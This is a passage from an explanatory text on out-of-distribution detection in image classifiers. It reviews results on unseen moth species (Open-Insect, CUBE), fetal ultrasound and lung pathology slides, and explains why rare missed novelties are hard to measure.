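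### Moths missing from the training list

Chen, Lang and colleagues (2025), in *Open-Insect*, extended this data into a test of unseen species. They trained classifiers on the known moths of three regions and tested 38 detection methods on three groups of species absent from training. The first group contains other moths recorded in or near the same region, which stand in for undiscovered species. The second contains Australian moths, which stand in for invasive species, and the third contains non-moth insects and spiders. The table gives the AUROC for each group in that order.

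| Method | Northeastern North America | Western Europe | Central America |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.867 / 0.936 / 0.943 | 0.860 / 0.932 / 0.945 | 0.867 / 0.880 / 0.890 |
| Energy | 0.728 / 0.782 / 0.910 | 0.697 / 0.760 / 0.888 | 0.853 / 0.867 / 0.918 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.736 / 0.792 / 0.944 | 0.717 / 0.771 / 0.941 | 0.821 / 0.835 / 0.921 |
| ASH | 0.725 / 0.780 / 0.915 | 0.692 / 0.759 / 0.891 | 0.829 / 0.845 / 0.920 |
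| Energy, trained with other moths as outliers | 0.874 / 0.951 / 0.925 | 0.846 / 0.948 / 0.895 | 0.900 / 0.938 / 0.912 |

Unseen local moths are the hardest to detect with nearly every method. In North America, three quarters of the local species share a genus with a trained species, compared with about one in eight of the Australian species. Models are therefore most likely to mistake unseen moths for trained species when those moths are local, which are also the ones most likely to turn up in a trap.

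Chen and colleagues checked whether the scores depended on the background. When they hid the insect, the AUROC of plain confidence on a subset of pictures fell from 0.800 to 0.466, about the level of guessing. When they hid the background instead, it fell only to 0.760.

Training with outliers helped most in Central America, where the list of known species was shortest. When Chen and colleagues replaced the extra moth images with everyday photos from Tiny ImageNet, the AUROC for local moths fell from 0.901 to 0.853 but rose slightly for other insects.

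Pretraining on pictures of living things also seems to help. BioCLIP is a species-recognition model pretrained on pictures from across the tree of life. Using plain confidence, a Central American classifier built on BioCLIP had an AUROC of 0.902 for local moths, compared with 0.850 for one built on an ImageNet model. Chen and colleagues excluded every species that BioCLIP had trained on from this test, but BioCLIP had probably trained on many other moths, which the ImageNet model had not.

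### Whether laboratory rankings held up

Plain confidence did better than energy, the Mahalanobis distance and ASH on both groups of moths in all three regions. This agrees with the cleaner ImageNet tests, where most alternatives no longer beat confidence when the new pictures came from the same source as the familiar ones. On insects other than moths, the alternatives sometimes did better than confidence, much as ASH did on ImageNet's far test sets.

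Energy was clearly better than confidence in Gorongosa but worse on North American moths. The two results don't really conflict, because Miao and colleagues trained their network to separate unfamiliar animals by energy, while Chen and colleagues first computed the score on an ordinary classifier. After the same kind of training, energy also did well on moths, as the last row of the table shows.

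The effect of pretraining also carried over. On ImageNet, a relative version of the Mahalanobis distance was one of the few scores to beat confidence fairly consistently. For local Central American moths, it scored slightly below confidence when the network started from random weights (0.850 against 0.867), but above it with ImageNet weights (0.890 against 0.860).

Some rankings change from one training run to the next. A nearest-neighbour score had AUROCs of 0.766, 0.395 and 0.769 for local North American moths across three runs that differed only by chance. A study with a single run could have ranked it near the middle or at the bottom of the methods compared.

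All these tests use known species as stand-ins for undiscovered ones. Chen and colleagues also had 197 pictures of 133 other moth species from Barro Colorado Island in Panama, 59 of them probably new to science, since their DNA differed by more than 1.5% from the closest match in a reference database. Methods that did well on the local moths also tended to detect more of these.

*CUBE* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports AUROCs for twelve methods on both the local Central American moths and the Panama pictures, and the two sets of scores have a rank correlation of about 0.96. Some of this agreement is expected, because both tests compare the new moths with known ones from the same dataset. The Panama pictures also come from a single team, while those of the known moths come from museums and public websites, so a detector might respond partly to differences in photography. Even so, this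 is the best evidence that a careful benchmark can predict how methods will rank on undescribed species.

CUBE gives each known species a second logit, meaning "looks like this species but isn't". Training raises this logit on pictures of extra moth species that resemble the known one. The method suits close lookalikes, but much of the progress since 2025 seems to come from a stronger network. A classifier trained only on known species already reached 0.929 on local moths, and CUBE raised this to 0.958.

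Even with an AUROC this high, most of the pictures flagged for a taxonomist can be false alarms. Tan and colleagues also report the average precision on the Panama pictures, which combines precision (the share of flagged pictures that show a new species) across all thresholds.

| Method | AUROC | Average precision |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis++ | 0.909 | 0.059 |
| FDBD | 0.944 | 0.190 |
| MixOE | 0.950 | 0.321 |
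| CUBE | 0.961 | 0.388 |

FDBD scores an image by how far its features lie from the boundaries between classes, and MixOE trains on blended images of known and extra moths. The highest and lowest AUROCs differ by only 0.052, but the highest average precision is more than six times the lowest.

Precision is low because the new cases are rare, as with the deer in the road scene. The benchmark has 18,163 test pictures of known Central American moths and 197 of new ones from Panama. If a detector flags 80% of the new pictures and 5% of the known ones, 85% of the pictures it sends to a taxonomist show known moths.

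Tan and colleagues also tried adding the place where each picture was taken. This raised the AUROC for Australian moths from 0.987 to 0.997, but lowered it for the Panama pictures from 0.961 to 0.957. The gain is misleading, since the Australian pictures presumably carry Australian coordinates, which are enough to distinguish them. Coordinates would not distinguish an Australian moth that had invaded Central America, because it would be photographed there.

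### Unfamiliar medical images

In medicine, too, the best detector depends on the kind of novelty. In *Influence of Classification Task and Distribution Shift Type on OOD Detection*, Wong, Christensen and colleagues (2025) studied fetal ultrasound images. Their main classifier decides whether an image shows the abdomen, brain, thigh bone or chest. They also trained classifiers to predict the scanner model, the type of image and the mother's body mass index, and combined each of the four tasks with eight uncertainty methods.

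For images from other hospitals, including some with less advanced scanners, uncertainty about the scanner was the best sign that an image was unfamiliar. For images of other body parts from the same source as the training data, the equivalent of an unseen class, uncertainty about the body part worked best by far. When the other body parts came from a different hospital, uncertainty about the scanner was again best, by a small margin, probably because the scanner classifier was detecting the change of equipment.

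Uncertainty about the scanner gave the best detector, but uncertainty about the body part was a better guide to when the main classifier should abstain. It kept accuracy higher on the remaining images, even among those from other hospitals. An image from an unfamiliar scanner may still be easy to classify. These clinical results support the theoretical point that detection and selective prediction need different scores.

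*Training-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection for Pathology Whole-Slide Images* (Kahya, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of detectors on more than 14,700 archived tissue slides. The familiar classes were the two most common subtypes of lung cancer. The paper's own method, ZIO, uses a model pretrained on slides and text. For each subtype, it averages the vector for the name with the vector from one example slide. It then scores a new slide by its similarity to the closer of the two averages. The table gives AUROCs for three groups of lung slides that show neither subtype.

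| Detector | Benign changes | Benign conditions resembling cancer | Rare lung cancers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZIO | 0.976 | 0.973 | 0.870 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.723 | 0.744 | 0.797 |
| Outlier exposure | 0.752 | 0.818 | 0.694 |

ZIO outperformed the other methods in every group, but its own weakest results were on the rare cancers, where a wrong label could do great harm. Its lead over the older methods may be somewhat inflated. To run those methods, Kahya and colleagues trained a ResNet-18, an image network, on the single vector that summarises each slide, which is an unusual use for such a network. All three groups come from different collections than the familiar slides, so differences in preparation may have helped the detectors tell them apart.

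The ranking of the older methods changed with the features used. On slides of pancreatic cancer, the Mahalanobis distance scored 0.911 and plain confidence 0.809 when one vector summarised the whole slide. When the features came from small patches instead, both scores fell and confidence was ahead, at 0.644 to 0.618. Kahya and colleagues also cite earlier work in which existing detectors for pathology generalised poorly to slides from outside institutions.

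### Failures that nobody counts

Field data also contain labelling errors. Volunteers in Gorongosa labelled a picture of a vervet monkey "warthog", but the network identified it correctly. Experts could identify only 38% of the moths in the AMI traps to species, so they could also have missed an unknown species among the other 62%. DNA can settle some of these cases, but a camera that only photographs insects doesn't collect any. *TerraIncognita* (2025), a benchmark for species discovery, describes an earlier system that combined images with DNA barcodes and did well on both known and unseen species.

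A new species that the system misses is even harder to find, because it is recorded as a familiar one. Two experts checked 1,000 random pictures that the Gorongosa system had accepted and found 88.6% of the labels correct. This is a sound estimate of overall accuracy, but the check is almost no use for measuring how often the system misses new species. The system had accepted about 490,000 pictures, of which five are known to show a leopard or a wild dog. A random sample of 1,000 has only about a 1% chance of including any of the five. For a 95% chance of finding at least one, the experts would have had to check about 220,000 pictures, or 45% of those accepted.
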